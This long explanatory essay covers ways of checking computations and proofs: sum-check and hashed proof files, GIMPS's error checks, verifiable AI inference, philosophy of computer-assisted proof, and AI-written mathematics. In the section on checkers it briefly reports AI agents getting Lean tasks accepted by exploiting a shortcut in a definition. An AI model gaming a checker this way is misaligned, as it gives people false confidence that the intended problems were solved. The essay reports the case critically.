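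The sum-check protocol, which dates from around 1990, does the same for long sums. In the following example all arithmetic is modulo 101, so only remainders on division by 101 count. Take

g(x, y) = xy + 2x.

The prover claims that the values of g add up to 5 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1.

1. The prover sends 5X, which is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) with X left open. Its values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 5, which add to 5 as claimed.
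2. The checker picks a random number, 7. Since 5X is 35 there, the prover must now show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) is 35.
3. The prover sends 7Y + 14, which is g(7, Y). Its values at 0 and 1 are 14 and 21, which add to 35.
4. The checker picks another random number, 10, where 7Y + 14 is 84. It works out g(7, 10) = 70 + 14 = 84 for itself, and accepts.

Adding the four numbers directly would have been easier than using the protocol, but with 30 variables the sum has more than a billion terms. The protocol then takes 30 short rounds, and the checker still calculates only one value of g.

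Suppose the prover instead claims that the sum is 6. The honest message, 5X, would fail at once because its values at 0 and 1 add to 5. The prover has to send a different line whose values there add to 6, such as 4X + 1. Two different lines cross at most once, and these two cross at X = 1. If the checker picks 7, the prover's line gives 29, but the true value is 35. The prover now needs a second line whose values at 0 and 1 add to 29, and might try 9Y + 10, which gives 10 and 19. The checker picks 10, gets 100 from this line but 84 from g, and rejects the claim. The checker would have missed the false claim only if it had picked 1 in the first round, or 2 in the second, where 9Y + 10 equals the honest line, 7Y + 14.

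The prover has at most one chance in 101 of avoiding detection in each round, so the probability that the false claim is accepted after two rounds is at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. With a modulus near 2⁶¹, the bound for two rounds is below one in a billion billion.

As in Freivalds's test, the checker must make each random choice after the prover has answered. A prover that knew the first choice would be 7 could send 36X + 86. Modulo 101, this line's values at 0 and 1 add to 6, and its value at 7 is 35, so the prover could answer honestly from then on.

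### From sums to whole computations

The polynomial g also represents the list 0, 0, 2, 3, which are its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Any list of numbers can be represented this way, and a list of a billion needs only 30 variables. One wrong entry changes the polynomial's value at almost every point. If the last number were 4 instead of 3, the polynomial would be 2xy + 2x, which differs from g by xy. Modulo 101, that difference is zero at only 201 of the 10,201 points, so comparing the two polynomials at one random point would reveal the wrong entry 98 per cent of the time.

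Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum used the sum-check protocol in 2008 to check whole computations. In their method, as *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the prover writes the computation as layers of additions and multiplications, so that each number in a layer is a sum of terms built from earlier numbers. The checker picks a random point for the output layer. The protocol then turns the claim about the output into a claim about the layer before it, again at random points. This continues layer by layer back to the input, which the checker knows and can evaluate itself.

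When the input includes data the checker does not have, such as a company's secret AI model, the prover first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the data. The prover can later prove the value of the data's polynomial at the checker's random point, but it cannot switch to different data.

Exchanging messages for every answer would be inconvenient, so most systems use a trick that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. The prover feeds everything it has sent so far into a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random, and uses that number as the checker's next choice. The checker later recomputes the hashes. The proof is a file that anyone can check at any time to confirm that the computer ran the program. A *zero-knowledge* version also keeps the prover's secret data hidden.

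This convenience adds assumptions. The interactive sum-check protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The version in a file is sound only if nobody can find two sets of data with the same fingerprint, and the usual analysis also treats the hash function as perfectly random, although no real hash function is. A cheating prover can also keep changing its message and hashing again until it gets a number that lets its false claim pass. With a modulus of 101, it would need only about fifty attempts on average to get such a number in one of the two rounds.

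Real systems therefore need far smaller error bounds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives such a bound for a system that proves the output of AI models. By that bound, a cheat who computed 2⁶⁴ hashes, about 18 billion billion, would have roughly one chance in 700 billion of getting a false claim accepted.

The trusted base also includes the checking program and the translation of the computation into polynomials. The translation is easy to get wrong. Modulo 101, for example, 10 × 11 is 9, so a careless translation would let a prover report 9 as the product of 10 and 11. Solberg's system works modulo a prime of about two billion and must prove at every step that the numbers stay small enough to prevent this.

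The prover has the most work to do. Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT, a system from 2025, on a server with 192 processor cores. The small language model GPT-2 took 94.55 milliseconds to process 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Memory can also be a problem. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports tests of a standard set of AI models on a server with four terabytes of memory.

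### The search for Mersenne primes

Proving that a program ran can require much less computing if the program repeats one simple operation. One example is the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), whose volunteers have used spare computer time since 1996 to look for primes of the form 2ᴾ − 1.

For most of that time they used the Lucas–Lehmer test. It starts with 4. Each step squares the last number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2ᴾ − 1. For P greater than 2, 2ᴾ − 1 is prime exactly when the result after P − 2 steps is 0. For 2⁷ − 1 = 127, the sequence is 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0, so 127 is prime.

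If the number is not prime, the test ends in some other number, and nobody can tell by looking whether that number is correct, so one faulty step among tens of millions could hide a prime. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* puts the error rate at about 1.5 per cent for runs with no serious errors reported and about 50 per cent for runs with a reported error.

GIMPS repeated every test, normally on a second computer, and compared the last 64 binary digits of the two results. If they differed, it ran the test again until two runs agreed. Each run also shifted the starting number by a random amount, so that a faulty multiplication routine would process different data each time.

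The second run usually came about eight years later. GIMPS announced a prime with P = 77,232,917 around the start of 2018, but volunteers did not finish double-checking all the smaller candidates until September 2025.

The first improvement was a check that a computer could make during a run. Robert Gerbicz proposed it in August 2017, according to Prime-Wiki's *Gerbicz error checking*, and it suits a slightly different test that consists almost entirely of squaring. If the computer saves its current number after every 1,000 squarings, then squaring any saved number 1,000 times should give the next one. So if the computer multiplies all the saved numbers except the last, and squares the product 1,000 times, it should get the product of all except the first. For a million squarings, the check adds about 2,000 operations, or 0.2 per cent.

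GIMPS adopted this check in 2018 and estimates that the results are more than 99.999 per cent reliable. It still repeated tests, because the check could not rule out a programming error or a forged result.

On 10 September 2020 GIMPS released software that made the second run unnecessary, using a method by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak. To prove that squaring x a total of T times gives y, the prover also supplies z, the number it reached halfway. This splits the claim into two, that T/2 squarings lead from x to z and that another T/2 lead from z to y. The checker picks a random number r and merges these into one claim, that T/2 squarings lead from xʳz to zʳy.

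For example, modulo 101, squaring 2 four times gives 4, 16, 54 and 88. The halfway number is 16. If r is 3, the new starting number is 2³ × 16, or 27, and the new end is 16³ × 88, or 80. Squaring 27 gives 22, and squaring 22 gives 80, which matches the new end. Each round halves the remaining work, so eight rounds would leave 1/256 of the original work.

GIMPS said that checking such a proof takes less than 0.5 per cent of the work of repeating the test. Testing a thousand candidates used to take at least 2,000 full runs and now takes the equivalent of about 1,005, so GIMPS expected its output to nearly double in the long run. In April 2021 it stopped assigning first-time Lucas–Lehmer tests, saying that the proofs had already saved tens of thousands of future double-checks. The older tests still had a backlog of several years of double-checks.

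These proofs can be faked, although GIMPS says they cannot. *Certifying Giant Nonprimes*, by Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues including Pietrzak himself, reports that the proofs used by GIMPS and a similar project catch accidental errors but give no guarantee against a dishonest volunteer. In the example above, a cheat could change the signs of both the result and the halfway number, claiming a result of −88, which is 13 modulo 101. If r is odd, the merged claim is then that squaring −27 twice gives 80, which is true because squaring removes the minus sign. Since r is odd about half the time, the cheat succeeds about half the time.

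A volunteer might use this trick to report a prime as composite but would gain little, since GIMPS offers $3,000 for each new prime. Hoffmann and colleagues designed a sound replacement for numbers of another form, k × 2ⁿ + 1. For the largest known prime of that form, the prover would do about 13,000 multiplications on top of the 31 million in the test, an increase of 0.04 per cent.

GIMPS still repeats the calculation when a number appears to be prime, which happens so rarely that the extra computing hardly matters. After a volunteer found the 52nd known Mersenne prime in October 2024, GIMPS spent a week confirming the result with several programs on several kinds of hardware.

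### Proofs of neural-network execution

People who use an AI model over the internet cannot see which model produces the replies. The provider might substitute a cheaper one, or an intruder might alter the text. With a proof of execution, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's parameters and attaches a proof to each reply.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why producing such a proof takes so much computing. The proof has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation, and the prover has to hash or otherwise process each one to commit to it. AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while a proof needs exact arithmetic modulo a large prime. For one text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's prover has to commit to about 600 billion numbers.

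Progress has been fast. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an early system that took 88.3 seconds to prove the output of an image classifier with 15 million parameters. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) called such proofs infeasible for large models. By November, FlashProve and Solberg's Sable had both proved outputs of much larger models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which comes from Anthropic and academic and industrial partners.

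| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens | Proving time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | not given |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | 64 | 147.7 s | about 1,560 times |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 41 to 50 times |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 1,024 | about 9 s on average, in batches | 72 to 94 times |

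These systems ran on different hardware and used different baselines, so the table shows the trend only roughly. Sable's slowdown is relative to its own engine for running the model. FlashProve's is relative to the time fast commercial-grade software takes to read a prompt, which is usually quicker than writing a reply of the same length. FlashProve also handles 24 requests at once, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. Even so, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

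Checking a proof can take longer than rerunning the model. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, while the graphics processor that ran the model needed about two seconds. An auditor who has the model and suitable hardware would do better to rerun the model. The proof is useful to someone who has neither, or who isn't allowed to see the model.

Sable is not yet suitable for that last group, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Someone could reconstruct the model's parameters from about 19,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose parameters are already public. FlashProve hides the parameters but not the model's architecture.

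A more awkward problem is that both systems prove the output of an altered model. AI models normally use rounded decimals, so their results can change with the order in which numbers are added. Sable and FlashProve use exact whole-number arithmetic instead, which slightly changes the model. Solberg reports that Sable's version of one model chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another.

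Small differences like these add up over a whole reply. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position. This isn't surprising, because if each token independently had a 6.8 per cent chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match completely only about once in 1,100 cases. A company that wanted to prove its replies exactly would have to serve customers the whole-number version. That may be acceptable, since Solberg's versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

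*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the original model unchanged and proving only a random sample of its calculations, with a margin for rounding. If half of the calculations were wrong, the probability that 105 random samples would all miss the errors is 1/2¹⁰⁵. But at the default settings, the guarantee does not cover a provider that skips just under half of the work on every reply. The method is also at an early stage, and took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

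A buyer would also need to ask how much of a reply the proof covers. FlashProve's main benchmark checked one generated token per request, although its developers also tried checking every token and found no measurable difference in speed. Sable covers the whole reply, including any random choices among possible next tokens and the decision to stop.

FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is sound, and wrote a slow checker in Lean that accepts only what the theorem covers. The faster checker for everyday use has no such proof, though the two checkers gave the same result on every test. Help Net Security says Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

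Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only which model produced an output, not whether the output is true. The proof will still pass if the committed model wrongly answers that 8,051 is prime, or if the model has a hidden flaw from its training. But it can help outside evaluators who have tested a model for safety confirm that the provider is serving the public the same model.

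## Whether one can know a result nobody has checked

A proof assistant can accept a proof that no person has read, and a company can show that its computers ran the program a customer asked for. The customer may then have excellent reasons to believe the answer. Philosophers have disagreed since 1979 about whether she knows it in the way that the clerk knows that 8,051 is not prime once he has multiplied 83 by 97. One of their answers would remove the sceptic's second premise, that nobody should rely on a machine's result until someone or something has checked it.

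A person's *warrant* for a belief is whatever gives them the right to hold it. Knowledge is *a priori* if its warrant does not appeal to observation, and *empirical*, or a posteriori, if it does. The clerk's multiplication gives him a priori knowledge that 8,051 is not prime. If he had read this in a reference book instead, he would know it empirically, because he would be relying on what he saw and on such books being accurate. A priori knowledge is not always safer than empirical knowledge. People make mistakes in multiplication, but nobody seriously doubts the empirical fact that the Earth goes round the Sun.

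### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken had proved with a computer three years earlier, was the first theorem that mathematicians knew only empirically. *The Crucial Role of Proof* (Womack, 1993) lists three features that Tymoczko thought proofs normally have: they convince mathematicians; they are formalisable, meaning that someone could rewrite them as formal proofs; and they are *surveyable*, meaning that a human mathematician can read through and check them.

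The four-colour proof convinced most mathematicians, and they believed that someone could formalise it, as Gonthier later did. But nobody could survey it, because the computer's part would take a person longer than a lifetime. Tymoczko's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians accept the theorem because a program reported that every pattern on the list was reducible.
2. Nobody has surveyed the calculation, so this report is a good reason only if such programs can be trusted.
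3. Whether they can be trusted is a fact about machines and programmers, which people learn by observation.
4. Knowledge of the theorem is therefore empirical.

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2025) state the premise about trust as "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims."

Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian who is a mathematical genius. Simon fills the gaps in his proofs by saying that the argument is too long to give but that he has verified it. The other Martians are so impressed that they use his results in their own proofs and give "Simon says" as the reason. Tymoczko thought that appeals to computers work the same way. People may have better evidence that computers are reliable than that Simon is, but that evidence is not a proof that anyone can survey.

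Secco and Pereira (2017) point out in *Proofs Versus Experiments* that Tymoczko used the word "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a whole proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking every step. They suggest using Bassler's (2006) distinction. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can see that the steps together prove the theorem. The four-colour proof clearly fails the local test but arguably passes the global one, since a mathematician can follow why an unavoidable list of reducible patterns would settle the question. Tymoczko therefore found a gap in one part of the argument, which the computer's report fills.

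### Whether ordinary proofs are any different

Tymoczko said that a proof contains everything it needs to convince a reader. His example was the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. If you write the numbers from 1 to 50 in a row and the numbers from 100 down to 51 underneath, each of the fifty columns adds up to 101, so the total is 50 × 101, or 5,050.

In 1980 Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that even this proof relies on four assumptions outside itself: that the method is sound, that the written procedure follows the method, that whoever did the arithmetic did it correctly, and that the answer on the page is the one they got. The four-colour calculation relies on the same assumptions. Detlefsen and Luker concluded that any proof involving calculation is partly empirical, whether a person or a computer does the calculating, so Appel and Haken had done nothing new in this respect.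 Computer proofs were not new either. Womack describes one from 1969, by Elsie Cerutti and Philip Davis, of an ancient theorem about points on two lines. The computer worked through some tedious algebra and printed "DE = 0". Cerutti and Davis wondered what would happen if an annoyed programmer had just told the machine to print that line.

One could object that each step of a calculation is obvious, and that a chain of obvious steps is a priori. Detlefsen and Luker answered that calculation is meant to work without insight. A person who calculates moves marks around on paper by rule, and relies on the paper, the pencil and their own eyes working properly.

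This shows that people depend on physical things when they reason, but this dependence seems too weak to make the reasoning empirical. If it were enough, nobody could know a priori that 2 + 2 = 4, since everybody needs a working brain to think it. Detlefsen and Luker needed a reason to count the pencil as part of the evidence, since it might only help someone get at the evidence.

Their comparison is still a problem for Tymoczko, who wanted ordinary proofs to stay a priori. Margarita Levin sharpened the problem in 1981 by imagining the whole population of China sharing out a calculation that no single person could survey. If the result would be an ordinary proof, the same calculation on a computer should be one too. Otherwise, using a computer isn't what makes the proof empirical, and many long proofs by groups of mathematicians are empirical as well.

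Paul Teller replied differently, arguing that surveying is how people find out that a proof is correct and has nothing to do with what makes it a proof. A mathematician's argument does not become a new kind of proof because a reader cannot follow it. People already use slide rules and tables of logarithms to check proofs, and Teller saw the computer as another such aid. Womack agrees, and adds that on Tymoczko's view the meaning of "proof" would depend on how long people live, so an argument that took just under sixty years to read might count as a proof while a slightly longer one would not.

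Womack doesn't accept everything a computer produces as proof. Michael Rabin's test for primes, for instance, uses the fact that if a number is not prime, a short calculation with any of at least half the smaller numbers will show it. As in Freivalds's test of a matrix product, repeated random trials make a wrong verdict very unlikely. Detlefsen and Luker would accept such a result as a proof. Womack says this really would change what "proof" means, because the trials leave a chance of error even if the computer does everything right.

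Teller and Womack seem to be right that mathematicians could accept the four-color theorem without changing their concept of proof, contrary to Tymoczko's claim. But this does not settle what anyone knows. A correct proof in a sealed envelope is still a proof, but the envelope's owner learns nothing from it until they have some reason to think it is correct.

The logician Dag Prawitz took a position between the two sides. According to Secco and Pereira, he accepted that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but denied that this made it less certain. A computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. At an early talk in Berkeley on the proof, Appel saw that listeners over forty could not believe in a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe in one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

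Tymoczko suspected that this confidence would not last. He asked what mathematicians would do if a computer produced a proof, too long for anyone to understand, that ordinary arithmetic was inconsistent. Womack replies that they would be just as suspicious if a person announced this, because the conclusion is so hard to believe. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture supports her view, since people looked for a bug in the checker and soon found one.

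### Trusting a computer as one trusts memory

In 1998 the philosopher Tyler Burge compared computers with memory, which offered a way to distinguish the evidence for a result from the tool used to reach it. Suppose that a mathematician in the middle of a long proof uses a lemma she remembers proving yesterday, without proving it again or first testing her memory. If her argument needed the premise "my memory is reliable", every long proof would depend on a fact about psychology. As Duede and Davey put it, mathematical papers would be full of claims about their authors' memories.

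Burge thought that memory only keeps yesterday's reasoning available, and that this reasoning is still her ground for believing the lemma. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes him as saying that such a process "constitutes no element in a justification".

He could say this because he recognised two kinds of warrant, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains. A justification consists of reasons that a person has. An *entitlement* is a right to rely on something without having reasons to. A child is entitled to believe what she sees although she has no theory of how eyes work. Her eyes have to be reliable, but she doesn't have to know that they are. The same distinction answers Tymoczko, because the four-colour program had to be reliable but nobody had to use its reliability as a premise.

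Burge counted Appel and Haken's program as a resource for reasoning, like memory, which people may believe unless they have grounds for doubt. His reason was that the program carried out reasoning that Appel and Haken could have done themselves, though much more slowly, and at any moment they could in principle have said which pattern it was examining and how. A thermometer is different because it provides a new fact about the world, so trusting one goes beyond reasoning.

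If Burge is right, the sceptic's second premise is false as it stands, and people may sometimes rely on a result that nobody has checked. The mere possibility of an unmarked error does not rule this out, because memory also fails without warning and people may still rely on it. On Burge's view, a chain of checkers may also end at something unchecked, provided that people are entitled to rely on it. Human checkers have no special place in the chain, because they depend on memory at every step and have the same kind of entitlement as the user of a well-understood program.

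The weaker premise that nobody should rely on a result they have reason to doubt still holds, and it requires a lot of checking. GIMPS knew that some of its runs went wrong without reporting a serious error, and Turing expected the Manchester computer to make mistakes. New programs nearly always have bugs, so anyone who has just written one has reason to doubt its results.

### Why the tests are not supposed to count

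People test new computers in a way they do not test their own memories. The referees of the four-colour paper even used a separate program to check the computer's part, and if the two programs had disagreed, nobody would have accepted the theorem. The reason for believing the theorem therefore seems to include these tests, which are observations.

Duede and Davey, who defend Burge, reply that the tests instead show that the machine can do our reasoning for us. Once people are satisfied of that, their justification for the theorem is the machine's reasoning. Similarly, an optician's test may show that a mathematician's new glasses are good enough to read with, but the test is not a step in any proof she reads through them.

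I find the comparison with glasses less convincing for the four-colour theorem, because a mathematician who reads a proof can see for herself why each step follows. From Appel and Haken's calculation she gets only a report that the patterns are reducible. Suppose two people receive the same correct printout. One knows how carefully the program was tested, and the other found the printout on a train. Most of us would say the second person ought to find out more before believing it, although he knows of nothing wrong with it. The first person's justification for believing it therefore seems to rest partly on the tests.

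Burge's defenders can answer that both people start with a reason for doubt, since everybody knows that programs have bugs, and that the tests only remove this doubt. Removing a doubt may be different from supplying a ground. If the mathematician hears that someone drugged her yesterday, and a blood test shows that nobody did, she can still use her lemma, and the blood test does not become part of its proof. But without the test she would no longer have been entitled to use the lemma. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence that removes a doubt belongs to the warrant, and whether the lemma then counts as a priori depends on the answer.

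Burge once argued that people can sometimes learn a fact purely a priori from someone else's word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later came to see this as a large mistake, because the listener has to perceive the words, and the warrant depends partly on that perception. He was writing about what people tell each other, but someone also has to read a computer's printout, so the same reasoning appears to make knowledge from computers at least slightly empirical.

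Others have continued to argue about whether computer proofs are empirical. McEvoy (2008), in *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs*, rejects four reasons for calling them so: that people cannot survey some of them, that their warrant includes claims about the reliability of computers, that the program or machine may contain errors, and that running a program is a kind of experiment. *Computers as a source of a posteriori knowledge in mathematics* replies that his defence fails and that the whole debate has oversimplified the issues. Wong thinks that Tymoczko shares a mistaken line of thought with Detlefsen and Luker, and outlines an account on which people can gain a priori knowledge from computers and from each other.

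Tymoczko never denied that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem. He said that they know it as people know facts in science. If he is right, a person can still know a theorem that nobody has surveyed, but will know it empirically. To conclude from this that nobody knows the theorem, the sceptic would have to claim that mathematics is known a priori or not at all, and it is hard to see why anyone should accept that.

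### From transparent programs to neural networks

In 2007 Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord objected that Tymoczko's critics and supporters had both focused on the program that finds a proof instead of the program that checks it. With a proof assistant like the one Gonthier used, people have to trust only the checker, which is small, even if the software that finds the proof is enormous. Arkoudas and Bringsjord concluded that a proof of this kind gives much the same justification as one that people can survey, and that this justification can sensibly be called a priori.

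Separating the search from the checking doesn't by itself make trust in the result non-empirical, because the small checker still runs on a chip. It does make Burge's comparison more plausible, since a person can understand the whole of a small checker, while hardly anyone can understand the whole of the search programs.

Duede and Davey combine the two ideas and apply them to AI. They call a program *mathematically transparent* to its users if the users understand what it is doing as a piece of mathematics. Two things are necessary for this. The users must know the method that the program follows, and they must be able to see how its code carries out the method. Appel and Haken's program met both conditions, although no one could follow the run itself. (Duede and Davey describe its task as colouring 1,834 maps with four colours. The actual test, for reducibility, was more complicated, but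 Appel and Haken understood that too.)

A trained neural network meets neither condition. Engineers know how they trained it and can print out all the numbers inside it, but in general nobody can say what method it uses to get from a question to an answer. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has learned from many examples to tell which graphs can be coloured with four colours. It makes no mistakes on a set of new graphs. A mathematician then gives it the 1,834 graphs from the four-colour proof, and it classifies all of them as four-colourable.

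The network's record is a reason, perhaps a strong one, to believe the report. But nobody knows what the network did, so nobody can say that it did the mathematician's reasoning for her. Her grounds are inductive, meaning that she expects the network to be right because it has been right before. Burge had said the same about a human genius, much like Simon, whose explanations nobody can follow. Duede and Davey do not count a belief held on such grounds as mathematical knowledge.

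Inductive grounds are also weaker than they look when a theorem depends on every case being right. Suppose the network made no mistakes on 10,000 test graphs. By the usual statistical rule, one can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But an error rate of 3 in 10,000 would still give about a 42 per cent chance of at least one mistake among 1,834 graphs. The calculation also holds only if the new graphs resemble the test graphs, and those in a proof may well be unusual.

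None of this matters if people can check what the network produces. Duede and Davey give the example of a cap set, a collection of points with coordinates 0, 1 and 2 in which no three points lie on a line, where lines are defined using arithmetic modulo 3. A system built on a language model found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check it, but checking it by hand would be slow. There are 130,816 pairs of points, and for each pair one has to confirm that the third point on their line is not in the set. At ten seconds a pair, that would take about nine working weeks, so in practice one would use a short program. A proof may therefore count as surveyable even if nobody would want to check it by hand.

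In their most interesting case, a network produces a proof too long for anyone to read. They suppose that it writes out the full proof as a tree of statements, which a transparent checker then goes through. At any moment, the checker's users could say something like "it is now on inference 15,435, and is testing whether the conclusion follows from these two lines". The checker does what a human checker would do, so if Burge is right about Appel and Haken, people who run it also have an a priori warrant for the theorem, although nobody understands how the network found the proof and nobody will ever read it. The warrant comes from the checker, and the network's own assessment of its proof adds nothing to it.

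This is a good answer to the worry about opaque machines, but it has the same difficulty with tests as Burge's account, on which it rests. Duede and Davey take their two conditions from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who also listed a third kind of transparency, knowledge of how a program ran on a particular occasion and on which hardware. Someone who worries about faulty chips will want that knowledge too, but Duede and Davey think that people are entitled to assume a program ran normally until something suggests otherwise.

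The Lean bug of 2026 shows how such a warrant can be lost and regained. Before July, users of Lean had no reason to suspect the missing check, so on this view someone who had verified a true theorem with a valid proof knew the theorem. After the announcement they had a reason for doubt, and needed to run a corrected checker before they could rely on the result again. Someone who believed the Collatz disproof never knew its conclusion, because the disproof was false.

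The checker also has to stay small enough to understand. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) asks what people should do when proof-checking systems become too large for anyone to audit. On Duede and Davey's account, such a system's verdict could be trusted only as far as its track record justified. A checker also justifies belief only in the formal statement. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a group of AI agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted by exploiting a shortcut in a definition. Anyone who took those verdicts to apply to the intended problems would have been wrong, however well they understood the checker.

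Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, reach the opposite conclusion from Duede and Davey. They argue that proofs from language models can never give a properly mathematical justification, even when a computer or a human has checked them. One of their reasons is that nobody can be confident that such a model will go on working as expected, however reliable it becomes. This is a serious objection to believing a model's report without checking it, but it has less force against computer verification, which checks a given proof and does not depend on what the model does next. Their claim about human checking is even harder to accept. If a mathematician has followed every step of a proof and found it valid, it is not obvious why it should matter who or what wrote it.

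Scientists normally rely on inductive grounds, and demanding more may be inappropriate. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that some uncertainty is unavoidable even when people do all the work, so requiring an AI system to be fully transparent before trusting its output may be too strict. A chemist can test a network's prediction by making the compound. The difficulty that Duede and Davey describe is specific to subjects where people expect a proof.

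### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

Someone who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 on a calculator and gets 5,050 knows the total. Someone who groups them into fifty pairs that each add up to 101 also knows why the total is 5,050, and can immediately work out that the numbers from 1 to 1,000 add up to 500 × 1,001, or 500,500. Running the calculator again, or proving that it works, would make the first person surer of the total, but they still wouldn't know why it is 5,050 or how to get the larger sum so quickly.

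The mathematician William Thurston thought that his colleagues cared more about understanding why a result is true than about knowing that it is true. In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he denied that they were trying to meet a production quota of theorems. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) takes as its motto a passage in which Thurston measures success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively". He thought that the controversy over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. People wanted to understand why four colours are enough, and they could not learn this from a report on a long list of patterns.

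If Thurston was right about this, then some of the resistance that Tymoczko tried to explain was not about knowledge. Avigad similarly argues that philosophers have mostly asked how mathematicians justify their claims, although mathematicians want more than justified claims. A formal proof does not help with this either. Gonthier's proof removed nearly all remaining doubt about the four-colour theorem but did little to explain why it is true.

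Mathematicians still do this work after a machine has finished. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) recounts that five mathematicians published a paper the same day with a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the argument and their reflections on it. They checked the result, but they also gave readers a short, digested argument, which a checker's verdict could not have provided.

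*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) said in September that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had read all 166 pages of a later OpenAI proof, though presumably someone could. That proof is surveyable by Tymoczko's definition, so it would have passed the test that the four-colour proof failed. But a readable proof that people haven't read gives them no more understanding than an unreadable one. It also gives them no knowledge, unless they have another reason to think it is correct.

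## Checking mathematics written by AI systems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them the unaided work of an unreleased AI model. Outside mathematicians had hardly begun to read them, so anyone who wanted to rely on a result needed some other reason to think it was correct. Some results had a formal proof in Lean, but somebody would have to check the rest by reading the prose.

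### The October manuscripts

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot.

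Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. That is about 156 results if each family has one main result. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain issues, and promised to fix them quickly and keep the earlier versions public. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

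OpenAI had been more careful in August, when it published ten results in a 249-page document. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that each result came with a formal proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of both the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. Two months later it had far more results but Lean proofs for fewer than half of them.

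Errors came to light within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements and hypotheses. OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the 722, but that counts only what one company found in its own work in a day, so it is weak evidence of how many errors remain.

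The number of problems attempted, 4,000, is a reason for caution about the rest. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the model solved 300 of them and the company's selection stopped 98 per cent of the 3,700 failures. The other 74 failures, which looked convincing enough to get through, would be published with the 300 correct results, so about a fifth of the published results would be wrong.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the results without Lean proofs have since been confirmed. One of the most striking claims in the October release, as reported in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This follows immediately from the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and which Alpöge proved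 in Lean in November. That confirms the claim but not OpenAI's argument for it, which could still contain a mistake.

### What expert readers catch

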